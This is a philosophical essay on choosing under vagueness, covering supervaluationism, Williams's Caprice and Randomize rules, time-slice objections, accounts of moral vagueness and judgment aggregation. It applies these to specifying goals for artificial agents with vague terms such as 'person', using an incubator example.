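Derek Parfit thought that psychological connectedness, not identity, is what matters in survival. Connectedness consists of links, such as memory and intention, between a person at one time and a person at another. Unlike identity, it comes in degrees. If Alpha is connected to Omega to degree 0.7, she should give Omega's later life 70% of its full weight. Investing is then worth −100 + 0.7 × 200 = +40, and rejecting is worth −90 + 0.7 × 100 = −20, so she should invest.

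David Lewis tried to reconcile this with the ordinary view that identity matters. On his account, a person is a series of momentary stages with strong enough psychological connections between them, and it is vague how strong is enough. Each precisification sets an exact threshold for the strength required. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a connection of degree 0.7 meets 70% of them, so "Alpha is Omega" is true on 70% of the precisifications.

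Williams points out that this isn't yet a reason for Alpha to care 70% as much. A supervaluationist who thinks only super-truth counts could accept all of Lewis's figures and still have no confidence that Alpha is Omega. Concern about identity yields Parfit's values only if s + gC equals s + 0.7g, so the confidence C has to be 0.7. Lewis's reconciliation therefore needs a further assumption, that confidence in a borderline claim should match the proportion of precisifications on which it is true. With that assumption, a borderline case works like a chance, and at degree 0.5 the values are again 0 and −40.

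But the assumption fails in another of Parfit's cases. A faulty teletransporter turns Scotty into two people, each fully connected to the original Scotty but not to the other. On Lewis's account, there were always two persons, who shared their early stages, and it is indeterminate which of them Scotty means by "I". Each answer is true on half the precisifications, so Scotty should discount a benefit to either successor by half. But Parfit's view allows no discount, because the connection is complete. To match Parfit's view, Scotty would have to be fully confident that he is the first successor and fully confident that he is the second.

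Williams concludes that different kinds of indeterminacy may call for different attitudes. This view is consistent, but it is inconvenient for a designer who wants one rule for every vague term in a goal. The even spread of thresholds is also an assumption chosen to fit Parfit's degrees, and it is unclear what would take the place of those degrees for "person" in the incubator.

### Caprice and Randomize

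To make sense of inconstancy, Williams describes Alpha's state of mind as a set of ordinary states of mind, one for each precisification. In some of them she is certain that she will survive, and in the others she is certain that she won't. In none of them is she 50% confident. Two rules connect this set to action:

- *Caprice*, which gets its name from Brian Weatherson, permits an option if and only if it is best on at least one precisification.
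- *Randomize* tells Alpha to choose at random, giving each option a chance equal to the proportion of precisifications on which it is best.

Caprice permits Alpha either to invest or to reject. She could obey it by rejecting every time, so it doesn't require her to vary her choice. If she is Omega on half the precisifications, Randomize requires her to invest with 50% probability.

Randomize is insensitive to how much is at stake. Once the prize is worth more than the party, making it a thousand times bigger doesn't raise the chance that Alpha will invest, so she would still turn down a fortune for a party half the time. Averaging avoids this result, and Randomize has to be very attractive in other ways to make up for it.

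Randomize does fit how people respond to the sorites argument. Suppose a speaker gains a point for saying something true and loses one for saying something false. Very few precisifications put the boundary between any given pair of neighbouring patches. A speaker who follows Randomize will therefore almost always deny that this patch is red and the next one isn't, even though every precisification puts the boundary somewhere.

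Caprice gives an unusual kind of permission, which Williams calls *weak* permissibility in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*. An option is weakly permissible if it is not definitely impermissible. Nobody can blame Alpha for investing while staying neutral on whether she is Omega, because blaming her assumes that she isn't. The paper applies the same idea to conflicts between values, following Broome's view that such conflicts are cases of vagueness.

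But weak permissibility is too lenient a standard. Suppose you have promised the bower bird something blue, and you can bring either a blue spoon or a fork on the border between blue and green. The fork is weakly permissible, yet you should obviously bring the spoon. Williams answers that whoever picks the fork relies on an arbitrary judgement to keep the promise, and that conscientious people do this only as a last resort. A simpler remedy is to rule out any option that is worse than another on some precisification and better on none. France was the obvious choice over Ireland in Elson's example for the same reason.

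### A cheaper deal

Suppose a second broker offers Alpha a cheaper deal. It leaves her enough money for a party worth 9 and brings Omega riches worth 86.

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega | Average at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest in full | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| Take the cheaper deal | +95 | −91 | +2 |
| Reject both | +10 | −90 | −40 |

The cheaper deal is second best on both kinds of precisification. It would be the best choice if Alpha had a real 50% chance of survival, or if her confidence matched a degree of truth of 0.5. Caprice forbids it because it is never best, and Randomize gives it zero probability. Alpha should reject both offers if only definite truth counts, but invest in full if truth on one precisification is enough.

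The cheaper deal seems reasonable because it never leaves Alpha more than 5 short of the best result. Investing in full leaves her 10 short if she turns out not to be Omega, and rejecting both offers leaves her 90 short if she is.

Williams accepts the prohibition, and says that action under indeterminacy "does not tolerate compromise". The paper's example is a patient on the border between life and death. The doctor can give an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre but cheap one, or none. The expensive treatment is best if the patient is alive, and giving none is best if the patient is dead. A doctor who was merely unsure whether the patient was alive might sensibly choose the cheap treatment, but the theory forbids that choice when it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive.

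The prohibition depends on leaving intermediate levels of confidence out of the set. If Alpha were also open to every level between 0 and 1, the cheaper deal would be best at all levels from about 1.2% to 64%, and Caprice would permit it. Many philosophers who use sets of probabilities to represent ordinary uncertainty include the intermediate levels. Williams thinks this would be ad hoc here, since on every precisification Alpha either is or isn't Omega. That may be a good reason to keep intermediate levels out of her beliefs, but it doesn't explain why she must refuse an option that limits her losses whether or not she is Omega.

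### Selling the investment back

Alpha faces a further problem when she has to choose more than once. Suppose she invests, and the broker then offers to cancel the contract and return half her money, enough for a mediocre party worth 5.

| After investing | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the buyback | +5 | −95 |
| Refuse it | +100 | −100 |

Each option is best on some precisifications, so Caprice permits both. But if Alpha invests and then accepts the buyback, she ends up with +5 or −95. Rejecting the original offer would have left her with +10 or −90, so she is 5 worse off whoever Omega is. If she makes each choice by a separate fair coin flip, she will invest and then accept the buyback a quarter of the time.

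Williams solves the problem with a scoreboard that lists precisifications, and Randomize uses only those on the list. Whenever Alpha acts, she crosses off the precisifications on which her action wasn't best. Investing therefore removes every precisification on which she isn't Omega, and on the rest she should refuse the buyback.

The scoreboard also helps to explain why people judging a series of colour patches feel pressure to carry on as before. Suppose 99 borderline patches run from red to orange, with 100 equally weighted places for the boundary. Someone who sees only patch 91 will call it red with a chance of 9 in 100. Someone who has already called the first 90 patches red has ten possible boundaries left, and will call patch 91 red with a chance of 9 in 10. Once people switch to orange, they also tend to go back and change their earlier answers, which Williams admits the model doesn't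 capture.

A designer who rules on a borderline case makes the goal more precise. With a scoreboard, the agent does this itself by acting on such cases. After enough forced choices, it may be following a much narrower goal than the one it received, and nobody with authority over the goal will have approved the change.

### Elga's objection

Adam Elga found a sequence of choices that the scoreboard doesn't handle. Alpha can invest now, reject now, or accept a few dollars, worth 1, to make the same choice in five minutes. Delaying looks obviously right, because whatever she then chooses, she will be 1 better off than if she had chosen it now.

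But Alpha knows that she will choose at random. If she is Omega, delaying is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56, which is less than the 100 she would get by investing now. If she isn't Omega, delaying is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−90) + 1 = −94, which is worse than the −90 she would get by rejecting now. Delaying is never best, so Caprice forbids it.

Assessing whole courses of action gives the opposite result. If Alpha is Omega, the best course is to delay and then invest, for +101. If she isn't, the best course is to delay and then reject, for −89. Both courses start with delaying, which the rule forbids.

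Williams has two main replies. The first treats the scoreboard as *bookkeeping*. Each precisification has a best complete plan covering every situation Alpha might meet. She may take a step if it belongs to one of the best plans she has not ruled out, and all of those begin with delaying. She only keeps a record of the plans she has ruled out, and never changes her mind about whether she is Omega. The drawback is that she no longer decides by asking which of her present options has the highest expected value, as people ordinarily do.

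According to the second reply, *mind-making*, Alpha really does make up her mind when she invests. She comes to believe that she is Omega, though she has no grounds for it. She also expects to act rationally in future. On the precisifications where she is Omega, it is rational to invest later, so she is certain that she will, and delaying is worth 101. On the others, she is certain that she will reject, and delaying is worth −89. Delaying is then best on every precisification.

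This reply keeps the ordinary way of deciding, but every state of mind that represents Alpha includes certainty about a choice that she knows is a matter of chance. Her new belief is also awkward to hold, because somebody with the same evidence could use the same method and reach the opposite conclusion, and Alpha would have to say that this person was wrong. She must therefore regard her own method as unreliable. Williams uses this to explain the anguish people feel over such choices when the stakes are high.

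For an artificial agent, keeping a record of past choices seems safer than adopting a groundless belief that some being is a person. A designer can correct the record, but the belief may already have influenced the agent's other conclusions.

Alpha may not let a coin decide under either reply. If the broker pays her the same few dollars to flip a fair coin between investing and rejecting, flipping is worth 56 or −94 and is never best. Yet it leads to the same outcomes, with the same chances, as delaying and then choosing at random. Williams finds this puzzling but defends it. Someone who flips a coin hasn't taken a side, so nothing comes off the scoreboard and she can still accept the buyback later.

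### Judging each moment separately

One could also deny that Alpha's earlier choices bind her. In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Moss (2015) objects to Williams's theory and defends *time-slice* theories, on which no basic rule of rationality connects what people think or do at different times. On these theories, what Alpha ought to do now depends only on her current state.

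Moss argues that we should understand people torn between interpretations of a decision in the way our theories understand people torn between incommensurable values. Sartre's student might stay with his mother one day and leave the next because he has come to care more about the Free French. Broome considered such a change of preference permissible. By analogy, if Alpha is inclined to think of Omega as herself when she invests, but no longer is when the buyback is offered, she may accept the buyback.

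She then loses 5 for certain. But people often lose money by changing their minds, for example by cancelling a holiday, and we don't usually call them irrational. The loss matters more for an agent that makes thousands of such choices, particularly if someone who knows its habits can keep selling it contracts and buying them back. So a designer has a practical reason to make the agent's earlier choices binding, even if rationality doesn't require it.

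The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. *Time-slice epistemology for Bayesians* (Cassell 2025) describes how sceptics about norms over time try to replace them with rules for single moments that have the same effect. Mind-making could supply such a rule. If Alpha now believes that she is Omega, that belief is enough reason to refuse the buyback, whatever she did before. But a time-slice theory gives her no reason to keep the belief overnight.

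### Is it ordinary uncertainty?

These special rules would be unnecessary if indeterminacy were just one more source of ordinary uncertainty. Williams tests that proposal on moral decisions, and first sorts the places where indeterminacy can enter a moral code:

- *In the words of the code.* Suppose the code forbids breaking promises. At a party, you said something to Mary that was a borderline case of promising her your vote, and you now prefer her opponent Fred.
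- *In what people promise.* Even if the code is precise, someone can promise not to work at the weekend, and "work" is vague.
- *In how the code combines considerations.* You have a box of goods to give either to an arts charity or to one for the homeless, and nothing fixes how much art is worth a night's shelter.

The goals of artificial agents can be indeterminate in similar ways. A goal may contain a vague word such as "person", an instruction the agent has agreed to follow may contain vague words, or there may be no exact exchange rate between two of the agent's goals. Rewriting a goal in terms of definite truth can help with the first two, but it has no obvious application to the third.

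On the epistemic account of vagueness, there is a fact about whether you promised, although nobody can know it. This supports treating the indeterminacy as uncertainty, so you could weigh the options by your confidence that you promised. The approach is attractively simple, but Williams raises several difficulties with it.

If you were simply uncertain which of two charities was better, and your expected values for them were exactly equal, an extra penny for one would settle which to choose. In hard choices between different values, such a small improvement doesn't settle the choice. This counts against treating these choices as uncertainty with exact probabilities, though sets of probabilities may avoid the problem.

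The right choice also depends on what you are uncertain about. Suppose an outcome is worth 1 if it meets some vague condition and 0 if it doesn't, and the alternative is worth 0.8. If you are uncertain about the facts and equally confident either way, the outcome has an expected value of 0.5, so you should choose the alternative. But Williams thinks that uncertainty about what is valuable shouldn't enter the calculation. If you are uncertain about that instead, then on his view the outcome is worth either 1 or 0, and because you can't tell which, you still don't know whether to choose it.

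A third difficulty concerns the word "permissible". Williamson says people don't know where a word's boundaries lie because slight changes in how people use the word would move those boundaries. This seems wrong for moral words. Williams therefore prefers a version of the reduction that Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron developed for statements about the future. On this version, indeterminacy is a basic feature of the world, but people should still have ordinary uncertainty about what is indeterminate.

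None of these versions specifies how confident Alpha should be. Unlike the machine with the 50% chance, the Cabinet doesn't come with known odds. Treating her attitude as uncertainty lets her take a weighted average, but she still has to find the weights.

### A power cut at stage 2

We can compare the policies on the running example. An incubator holding a being at stage 2 loses power, and without help the being will suffer a grade 4 injury. Such an injury counts as harm on every precisification, so the only open question is whether the being is a person. Preventing the injury is worth 100 if the being is a person and nothing otherwise. A generator costs 20 and always works. A battery costs 5 and works 70% of the time.

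| | Threshold at stage 2 | Threshold at stage 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | +80 | −20 |
| Battery | +65 | −5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The next day, the same thing happens to a being at stage 3, which counts as a person on two of the three thresholds. In the table, the thresholds have equal weight for any policy that uses weights.

| Policy | Stage 2 | Stage 3, the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Only definite truth counts | nothing | nothing |
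| Truth on one precisification is enough | generator | generator |
| Confidence matches the degree of truth | battery | generator |
| Caprice with a scoreboard | generator or nothing | generator if used before, otherwise either |
| Randomize with a scoreboard | generator with chance 1/3, otherwise nothing | generator if used before, otherwise generator with chance 1/2 |
| Caprice, each day judged separately | generator or nothing | generator or nothing |

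In the last row, the agent may protect the stage 2 being and let the stage 3 being suffer the injury. No admissible threshold makes both choices right, because if the stage 2 being is a person, so is the stage 3 being. An agent that judges each day separately can therefore violate this connection in its actions even if all its beliefs respect it.

Caprice would permit the agent to do nothing even if the generator were free. With the threshold at stage 3 or 4, no person is harmed either way, so doing nothing is tied for best. A designer who adopts Caprice therefore also needs the rule against options that are worse on some precisification and better on none.

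Under the policy that uses degrees, the battery is the best choice for any confidence between about 7% and 50% that the stage 2 being is a person, so people who disagree widely about the weights could still agree to use it. Under Caprice and Randomize, the battery is the only option the agent may not choose.

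## Whether moral terms are vague in the way the theory needs

The rules for choosing under indeterminacy all assume a set of admissible precisifications. Supervaluationists usually derive that set from the way people use words. David Lewis, whom Dougherty (2013) quotes in *Vague Value*, called vagueness "semantic indecision", because speakers have never settled which of several precise meanings a word has. Every meaning that fits their usage therefore remains admissible. This account is plausible for "bald" but less obviously right for "permissible", because many people think that what is permissible doesn't depend on how anyone talks.

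In *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, Schoenfield (2016) gives the example of Darryl, who is watching his two-year-old daughter in a city park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and there seems to be no exact second at which looking away becomes impermissible. If "permissible" works like "bald", each precisification sets a cut-off, say between 30 and 40 seconds, and a cut-off is admissible because it fits what English speakers say about the clear cases.

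### Cheryl and the anthropologist

Schoenfield's argument concerns *robust moral realism*, the view that moral truths are necessary and that moral properties belong to the basic structure of the world, whatever people think about them. The conclusion is that, for a robust realist, any moral vagueness is *ontic*. This means that it would remain even if people knew everything and spoke a perfect language, one made for describing the world at its most basic level. The argument runs as follows:

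1. For a robust realist, an act doesn't become permissible because people call it permissible.
2. If moral vagueness comes from language alone, then either slight changes in usage change which acts "permissible" applies to (the *shifty* view), or they don't (the *rigid* view).
3. On the shifty view, people could settle moral questions by studying usage, which a realist can't accept.
4. On the rigid view, no amount of agreement in usage could make "permissible" precise. The vagueness would therefore remain in a perfect language, so it is ontic.
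5. Moral vagueness isn't a kind of ignorance either.
6. So if there is any moral vagueness, it is ontic.

The third step depends on a story in which Cheryl and her partner are agonising over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible. An anthropologist gives them surveys of how people in their community use the word "permissible". After working through the data all night, they find that every precisification consistent with local usage permits the abortion, and they are relieved. This seems a bizarre way to settle a question about abortion, though nobody would mind settling a borderline case of baldness this way.

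The shifty view doesn't imply that usage *makes* the abortion permissible. If another community used the word "permissible" a little more liberally, its members would mean something slightly different by it. They could then truly say "looking away for 50 seconds is permissible" even if doing so is not permissible for Darryl in our sense of the word. The problem is that Cheryl could learn what she wanted to know from the surveys. Other people's moral opinions might also be evidence as testimony is, but on the shifty view the surveys would settle the matter even if her neighbours were poor judges of right and wrong.

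In support of the fourth step, Schoenfield considers how a realist might keep the reference of "permissible" fixed. Some properties may be *reference magnets*, which a word refers to even if its usage varies slightly, because they mark real divisions in the world. If one property were the strongest magnet, "permissible" would refer to it and wouldn't be vague. Suppose instead that all the cut-offs from 30 to 40 seconds are equally magnetic. If usage can narrow the range, then people who firmly refuse to call anything over 35 seconds permissible mean something different from people who firmly accept everything under 35 seconds, and the view is shifty. If usage can't narrow the range, the word would stay just as vague even if everyone agreed about every case. Schoenfield infers that language isn't the source of the vagueness.

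### A word that usage can't make precise

In *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, Sud (2019) accepts that moral terms keep their reference when usage shifts slightly, but denies that this makes their vagueness ontic. Sud adopts a theory on which a word's reference depends on the inferences people make with it. People who accept that an act was wrong go on to blame whoever did it, and "wrong" refers to whatever property makes this step most rational. Which acts they call wrong has no effect on the reference. A community with laxer opinions therefore refers to the same property as we do, but disagrees with us about which acts have it.

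The vagueness of moral terms comes from ties between precise properties. Suppose two such properties, wrong₁ and wrong₂, differ over cases such as amputating a bystander's arm to save five people, which is wrong₁ but not wrong₂. It's hard to believe that blaming people for wrong₁ acts is definitely more rational than blaming them for wrong₂ acts, or the reverse. The two may be equally rational, or it may be indeterminate which is more rational, because "blame" and "rational" are also vague. Either way, "wrong" has two admissible precisifications, and a survey couldn't rule out either one.

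Schoenfield considered a theory of this kind and replied that if nothing determines which property fits the role, even a perfect language would contain a vague word for it. Sud answers with two invented words, "elecuark" and "quarton". One refers to the property of being an electron and the other to the property of being a quark, but nobody has said which is which. "This is an elecuark" can then be indeterminate in a language whose words refer only to basic features of the world, even though nothing about electrons is vague. A fair test for ontic vagueness therefore needs a language in which every word has a settled reference. Such a language could have separate words for wrong₁ and wrong₂, and nothing in it would have to be indeterminate.

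Sud seems right about the test, so the fourth step fails. But the reply requires very many precise moral properties that differ by only one second or one life. Sud admits that realists may not like this, but points out that anyone who combines realism with a semantic account of moral vagueness has to accept it anyway.

On Sud's account, a designer can't make "wrong" more precise by ruling that more acts count as wrong, in the way that ruling that stage 3 counts as a person made "person" more precise. The ruling would only express the designer's opinion about which acts are wrong. Sud suggests that idealised speakers could have words for the precise properties if they responded to each one slightly differently, for example by blaming people a little more severely for wrong₂ acts. A designer would have to specify the agent's responses to wrongdoing in that much detail, and Sud doubts that real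 speakers could notice such small differences.

### Reference that shifts

Wen (2024), in *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness*, instead defends the shifty view, on which moral sentences about borderline cases are indeterminate and changes in usage can help to move a moral term's reference. Wen takes the mechanism from Gareth Evans's theory of names. In that theory, speakers build up a file of descriptions for a name, and the name refers to whatever matches the dominant descriptions. "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland, but a misunderstanding changed the file, and the name came to refer to the island. Similarly, when people call an abortion at 150 days permissible, they add a description to the file for "permissible", and enough additions can shift the word's reference.

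Wen responds to the story about the anthropologist that usage contributes to a word's reference without fully determining it, much as human activity contributes to global warming without giving people control over the result. This doesn't seem to be enough. If usage makes any difference, the surveys help Cheryl somewhat with her question. If she also knew the other factors, and they weren't moral facts, she could answer it without any moral thinking.

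Wen credits another objection to Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*. Even if the surveys reveal which property "permissible" picks out, Cheryl may not know which acts have that property. This would be a good objection if the property were hard to detect. But if the candidate properties differ only in the number of days they allow, as they seem to in Schoenfield's story, Cheryl can tell which acts have the property by counting the days.

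Wen's examples of precisifications are a bigger problem. One comes from a philosopher who supports abortion and another from an activist who opposes it. Their disagreement is moral, which is different from drawing the line in different places among cases that both regard as open. If every sincere moral opinion counts as an admissible precisification, almost every disputed moral claim is indeterminate, and an agent would have few moral claims left to rely on.

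Wen also allows that the file for "permissible" might end up matching nothing, and treats this as an ordinary truth-value gap. But then even "abortion after one day is permissible" would lack a truth value, although Wen's account makes it super-true.

Wen recommends the account mainly to *minimal* moral realists, who think that "it is a fact that genocide is wrong" means no more than "genocide is wrong". This is a sensible retreat, but Schoenfield's argument was only about robust realism.

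### A sharp line nobody can find

The fifth step of Schoenfield's argument is that moral vagueness isn't ignorance of a sharp boundary. Williamson explains such ignorance by saying that slight changes in usage would move the boundary. His explanation therefore also requires moral terms to be shifty, so the anthropologist could in principle help Cheryl in this case too.

Schoenfield considers two substitutes. The first is Roy Sorensen's view that nobody can know the truth about a borderline case because nothing in the world makes it true. His explanation assumes that people know truths through causal contact with whatever makes them true, but few realists think people learn moral truths that way. On the second, luck determines which precise meaning a vague word has, as if speakers had held a lottery. Schoenfield asks why the result of a lottery should persuade someone who wants an abortion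 not to have one.

Dougherty describes an epistemic account that suits realists better. If orangutans form a natural kind with an exact boundary, the word "orangutan" refers to that kind, even though no biologist could find out exactly where it ends. If permissible acts also form a single kind, "permissible" has one correct boundary, however messy people's usage is.

Dougherty draws two consequences. First, some moral facts would be unknowable. If a promise to be on time obliges someone to pay for a taxi only when it costs less than $35.41, nobody could discover that figure by reflection, so nobody could act on it. Second, the distinction between right and wrong might matter less than people think, because one millisecond of pleasure could determine whether someone has received enough compensation for a broken toe.

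In *Moral Vagueness*, Constantinescu recalls that Plato's Socrates put the difference in pleasure and pain between the just and the unjust man at 729, and finds such exactness comic. Schoenfield reports that Constantinescu also argues that a moral reason must be one that a person could recognise by reasoning better, which rules out boundaries that are unknowable in principle.

Hawthorne defends epistemicism about moral terms and argues that the recent objections to it fail. According to Wen, Hawthorne thinks that humans can't know without help where the terms' boundaries are, but that an omniscient being could. If so, the boundaries are knowable in principle, but people still can't use them to decide what to do.

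### If moral words express attitudes

Expressivists explain "stealing is wrong" by the attitude it expresses, such as disapproval of stealing, rather than starting with a property that "wrong" refers to. As Gamester (2025) points out in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, they therefore can't simply assume a range of candidate meanings for a supervaluationist to compare. They might use precise degrees of disapproval instead, but disapproving of an act to any degree seems enough for thinking it at least somewhat wrong. Besides, "permissible" is vague although permissibility doesn't come in degrees.

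According to Gamester, to *think* that a moral question is indeterminate is to think that the non-moral facts, given the correct moral principles, don't warrant a verdict either way. Someone who thinks this about a 30-second diversion expects that learning more about Darryl and the park wouldn't help settle the question.

Gamester then proposes a test for when such thoughts are correct. A verdict is *stable* if it would survive every further change that the person holding it would regard as an improvement to their moral outlook. A moral claim is determinately true if it is the only stable verdict that any reasonable person could reach on the question through moral inquiry. The question is indeterminate if reasonable people could reach no stable verdict, or could reach opposite ones.

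An expressivist can use this test to reconstruct supervaluationism. The admissible precisifications of "permissible" are the boundaries that agree with every determinate verdict and respect the penumbral connections. Gamester acknowledges that these precisifications don't explain the indeterminacy, since the test has already determined which questions are indeterminate.

The proposal depends heavily on who counts as reasonable, which Gamester leaves open. If many outlooks count, permanent disagreements could make much of morality indeterminate. A designer would therefore have to take a moral position on whose outlooks to consider, and couldn't find the admissible precisifications by studying language alone.

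### What would make a cut-off admissible

The table applies these accounts to how many seconds Darryl may look away. Schoenfield doesn't choose between theories of ontic vagueness, so the row for ontic vagueness adapts one that Dougherty attributes to Elizabeth Barnes and Robert Williams. On that theory, reality does not settle which of two possible states of affairs obtains.

| Account | A cut-off is admissible if | Can people make "permissible" more precise by agreeing on cases? |
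|---|---|---|
| Semantic indecision | it fits how people use the word | yes |
| Schoenfield | the moral facts leave it open | no |
| Equally natural kinds | it fits usage roughly and marks as real a division as its rivals do | only if the view is shifty |
| Sud | no other makes the practical inferences from the word more rational | no |
| Wen | it matches some speaker's way of specifying the word | partly, since other factors also affect reference |
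| Epistemicism | it is the one correct cut-off | no, because the word is already precise |
| Gamester | it respects all determinate verdicts and penumbral connections | only if their agreement would survive further inquiry |

On several of these accounts, a designer can't make "permissible" more precise just by ruling on borderline cases. The designer can still replace the term with a rule, such as "never look away for more than 30 seconds" for an agent that looks after children. That may be a good rule, but an agent that follows it perfectly might still do something impermissible.

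### "Person" and "permissible"

"Permissible" is a *thin* moral term, which evaluates an act without describing it. "Person" is much more descriptive and seems closer to "bald", so one might hope to explain the vagueness of "permissible" by the vagueness of "person". On this explanation, usage leaves it indeterminate whether a nineteen-week embryo is a person, and that makes it indeterminate whether destroying the embryo is permissible.

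Dougherty thinks this explanation is more controversial than it looks. The embryo resembles a zygote in some morally important ways and a newborn in others. These resemblances could make both "person" and "permissible" unclear, even if the vagueness of "person" doesn't explain that of "permissible". Anyone who thinks it does has to say why people's habits in using "person" should affect what "permissible" applies to.

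Dougherty suggests two possible connections. A moral term might mean the same as a descriptive phrase, as when some utilitarians apparently took "right" to mean "productive of the most pleasure possible". Or what is permissible might depend on a text that contains the word "person", such as a law or a hypothetical contract.

An agent with a written goal is in much the same position as someone bound by such a text. Whether an outcome meets the goal "no person is harmed" depends on what those words mean. Semantic indecision can therefore explain why it is indeterminate whether the goal is met at stage 2, whichever account of morality is right. The anthropologist's surveys would also be useful, because an agent that wants to know what its designer's words cover should study how people use them.

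But the surveys wouldn't tell the designer whether it is wrong to injure the stage 2 being. Dougherty points out that someone who learns that usage doesn't settle whether a reddish-orange patch is red has nothing left to wonder about, while someone who learns the same about "permissible" and a nineteen-week fetus still has to decide what to do. Even someone who has to choose between two borderline red objects after being told "bring the red object!" faces a bad order rather than a deep puzzle. An agent that cares only about its stated goal is in the same position, but its designer may face a real moral dilemma.

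This contrast depends on what the designer means by "person". Sud suggests that "person" may keep its reference under small shifts in usage, as "wrong" does. That is plausible if the word means a being with a certain moral status, because people who draw the line at different stages then seem to have a real disagreement, but less plausible if it means a being with a list of capacities. "Harm" can likewise mean either an injury of a certain kind or a setback serious enough to matter morally. A designer who wants rulings on borderline cases to make the goal more precise should choose the descriptive senses and tell the agent which senses are meant.

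### Unclear standards of safety

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) use theories of vagueness to discuss developers' lack of agreed criteria for whether an AI system is safe. They match three accounts of vagueness to three views about norms and three kinds of feedback that developers might seek.

| Account of vagueness | Related view about norms | Feedback |
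|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | There is a best option, but people are uncertain which it is | Learn people's preferences from their behaviour |
| Ontic incomparabilism | No single scheme can capture all human values | Let people refuse a system |
| Semantic indeterminism | Different communities draw lines in different places | Check whether outcomes are fair to different groups |

Dobbe and colleagues argue that none of these is enough by itself. Some behaviour is hard to observe, or shouldn't be observed, so developers can't learn preferences from it. Refusal may not lead to a better system. Formal definitions of fairness can leave out what people outside the field mean by the word. Mathematics alone can't resolve the vagueness, so Dobbe and colleagues say developers should consult the people a system affects and allow dissent throughout its development. They call the decisions that remain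 "hard choices", a term from Chang's work on parity.

Their "semantic indeterminism" shares little with supervaluationism except that both locate vagueness in language. They define it as the view that people can determine a concept only as far as their community agrees on its definition, and they imagine Persians, Romans and Greek city-states confidently drawing different cut-offs for "heap". But a community with a confident cut-off has a precise word, so the differences between these communities are closer to ambiguity. Supervaluationism is about a word whose cut-off a single community has left open. It also makes some claims true even where nobody agrees about the cases, such as "a person was killed or a thing was destroyed" at stage 2, and a definition based on agreement doesn't explain why.

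Epistemicism also fits preference learning only loosely. Dobbe and colleagues suggest that more information may help reveal a hidden boundary, but on Williamson's account people can't find the boundary of a vague word by collecting more data. A supervaluationist could also study people's behaviour to learn how they use "safe", and an epistemicist could let people refuse a system. Silk, in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, similarly argues that particular theories of vagueness have less far-reaching implications for law than people often think.

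The main conclusion doesn't depend on how these accounts match up. If several standards of safety are admissible, we can calculate which systems pass all of them, but not which standard to adopt when they conflict. Someone has to choose, and Dobbe and colleagues make a reasonable case for involving the people who will live with the result.

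## Unanimity, majority or one correct precisification

When admissible standards conflict, a natural rule is for an agent to accept any claim that is true on more than half of the precisifications. If all precisifications have equal weight, the degrees of truth discussed earlier measure the proportion on which a claim is true. Katz (2013) proposes the same measure in *Measurement of Vague Predicates*.

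List and colleagues examine such proposals using *judgment aggregation*, which studies how courts and committees can combine their members' verdicts on logically connected claims. They treat each precisification as a voter with a verdict on every sentence, and each theory of vagueness as a rule for combining those verdicts.

### What goes wrong with majorities

Suppose a being at stage 3 suffers a grade 3 injury.

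| Claim | True on how many of nine | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 3 is a person | 6 | true |
| A grade 3 injury is harm | 6 | true |
| Stage 3 is a person and a grade 3 injury is harm | 4 | false |

An agent that followed the majority of precisifications would believe that the being is a person, that the injury is harm, and that no person was harmed, even though no precisification makes all three claims true.

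Committees have the same problem. In Dietrich and List (2007), *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, a three-member government is considering action against a country that may have weapons of mass destruction. Each member's views are consistent, but majorities accept three claims that can't all be true: the country has no such weapons, action is right if and only if it has them, and action is right.

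Majority rule works better with one vague term. The three precisifications of "person" can be ordered by their thresholds, which are stages 2, 3 and 4. "Stage 2 is a person" is true only on the first, and "stage 3 is a person" is true on the first two. If every claim under consideration is true on one side of a single point in this order and false on the other, the majority always agrees with the middle precisification, so its verdicts are consistent. Here the middle threshold is stage 3, so by majority stage 3 is a person and stage 2 is not.

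List and colleagues suggest that a single vague predicate might produce such an order, but see no reason to expect one with several predicates. The running example has no such order. The three precisifications on which stage 3 is not a person would have to be together at one end of the line, and so would the three on which a grade 3 injury is not harm. The two groups can't occupy the same end, because they have different members, and they can't occupy opposite ends, because they share one member.

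Even with one term, the order has to suit every claim the agent considers. "Stage 3 is a person and stage 2 is not" is true only on the middle threshold, so it is false on most thresholds even though each of its parts is true on most. Majority verdicts about "person" are therefore consistent as long as the agent asks only which stages are persons, not where personhood begins.

### Five conditions

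List and colleagues propose five conditions for a rule that combines the verdicts:

1. The rule gives a result for every possible combination of classical verdicts.
2. Whatever follows from sentences that are true overall is also true overall.
3. If all the precisifications agree about every sentence, the overall verdicts are the ones they agree on.
4. Whether a sentence is true overall depends only on which precisifications make that sentence true.
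5. Every precisification makes a difference to the result in at least one possible situation.

The fourth condition is *sentence-wise independence* and the fifth is *sensitivity*. Majority voting fails the second condition. List and colleagues prove that supervaluationism is the only rule that meets all five, provided that the sentences under consideration include every sentence we can build from them with "not" and "and".

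The proof uses *winning coalitions*. A set of precisifications is a winning coalition for a sentence if the sentence is true overall whenever exactly those precisifications make it true. Independence lets us describe any rule by listing its winning coalitions, and the logical connections between sentences force the list to be the same for every sentence. The list has three further properties:

- The set of all the precisifications wins, and the empty set doesn't.
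- A winning coalition still wins if we add members to it.
- If two coalitions win, so does their overlap. Suppose A is true on exactly the first coalition and B on exactly the second. Both are true overall, so by the second condition "A and B" is true overall too, and it is true on exactly the overlap.

With finitely many precisifications, we can intersect winning coalitions until we reach the smallest one. It has at least one member, since the empty set doesn't win, and a sentence is true overall exactly when it is true on every member. A precisification outside this coalition would never make a difference, which would violate sensitivity. So the smallest winning coalition contains all the precisifications, and truth requires unanimity.

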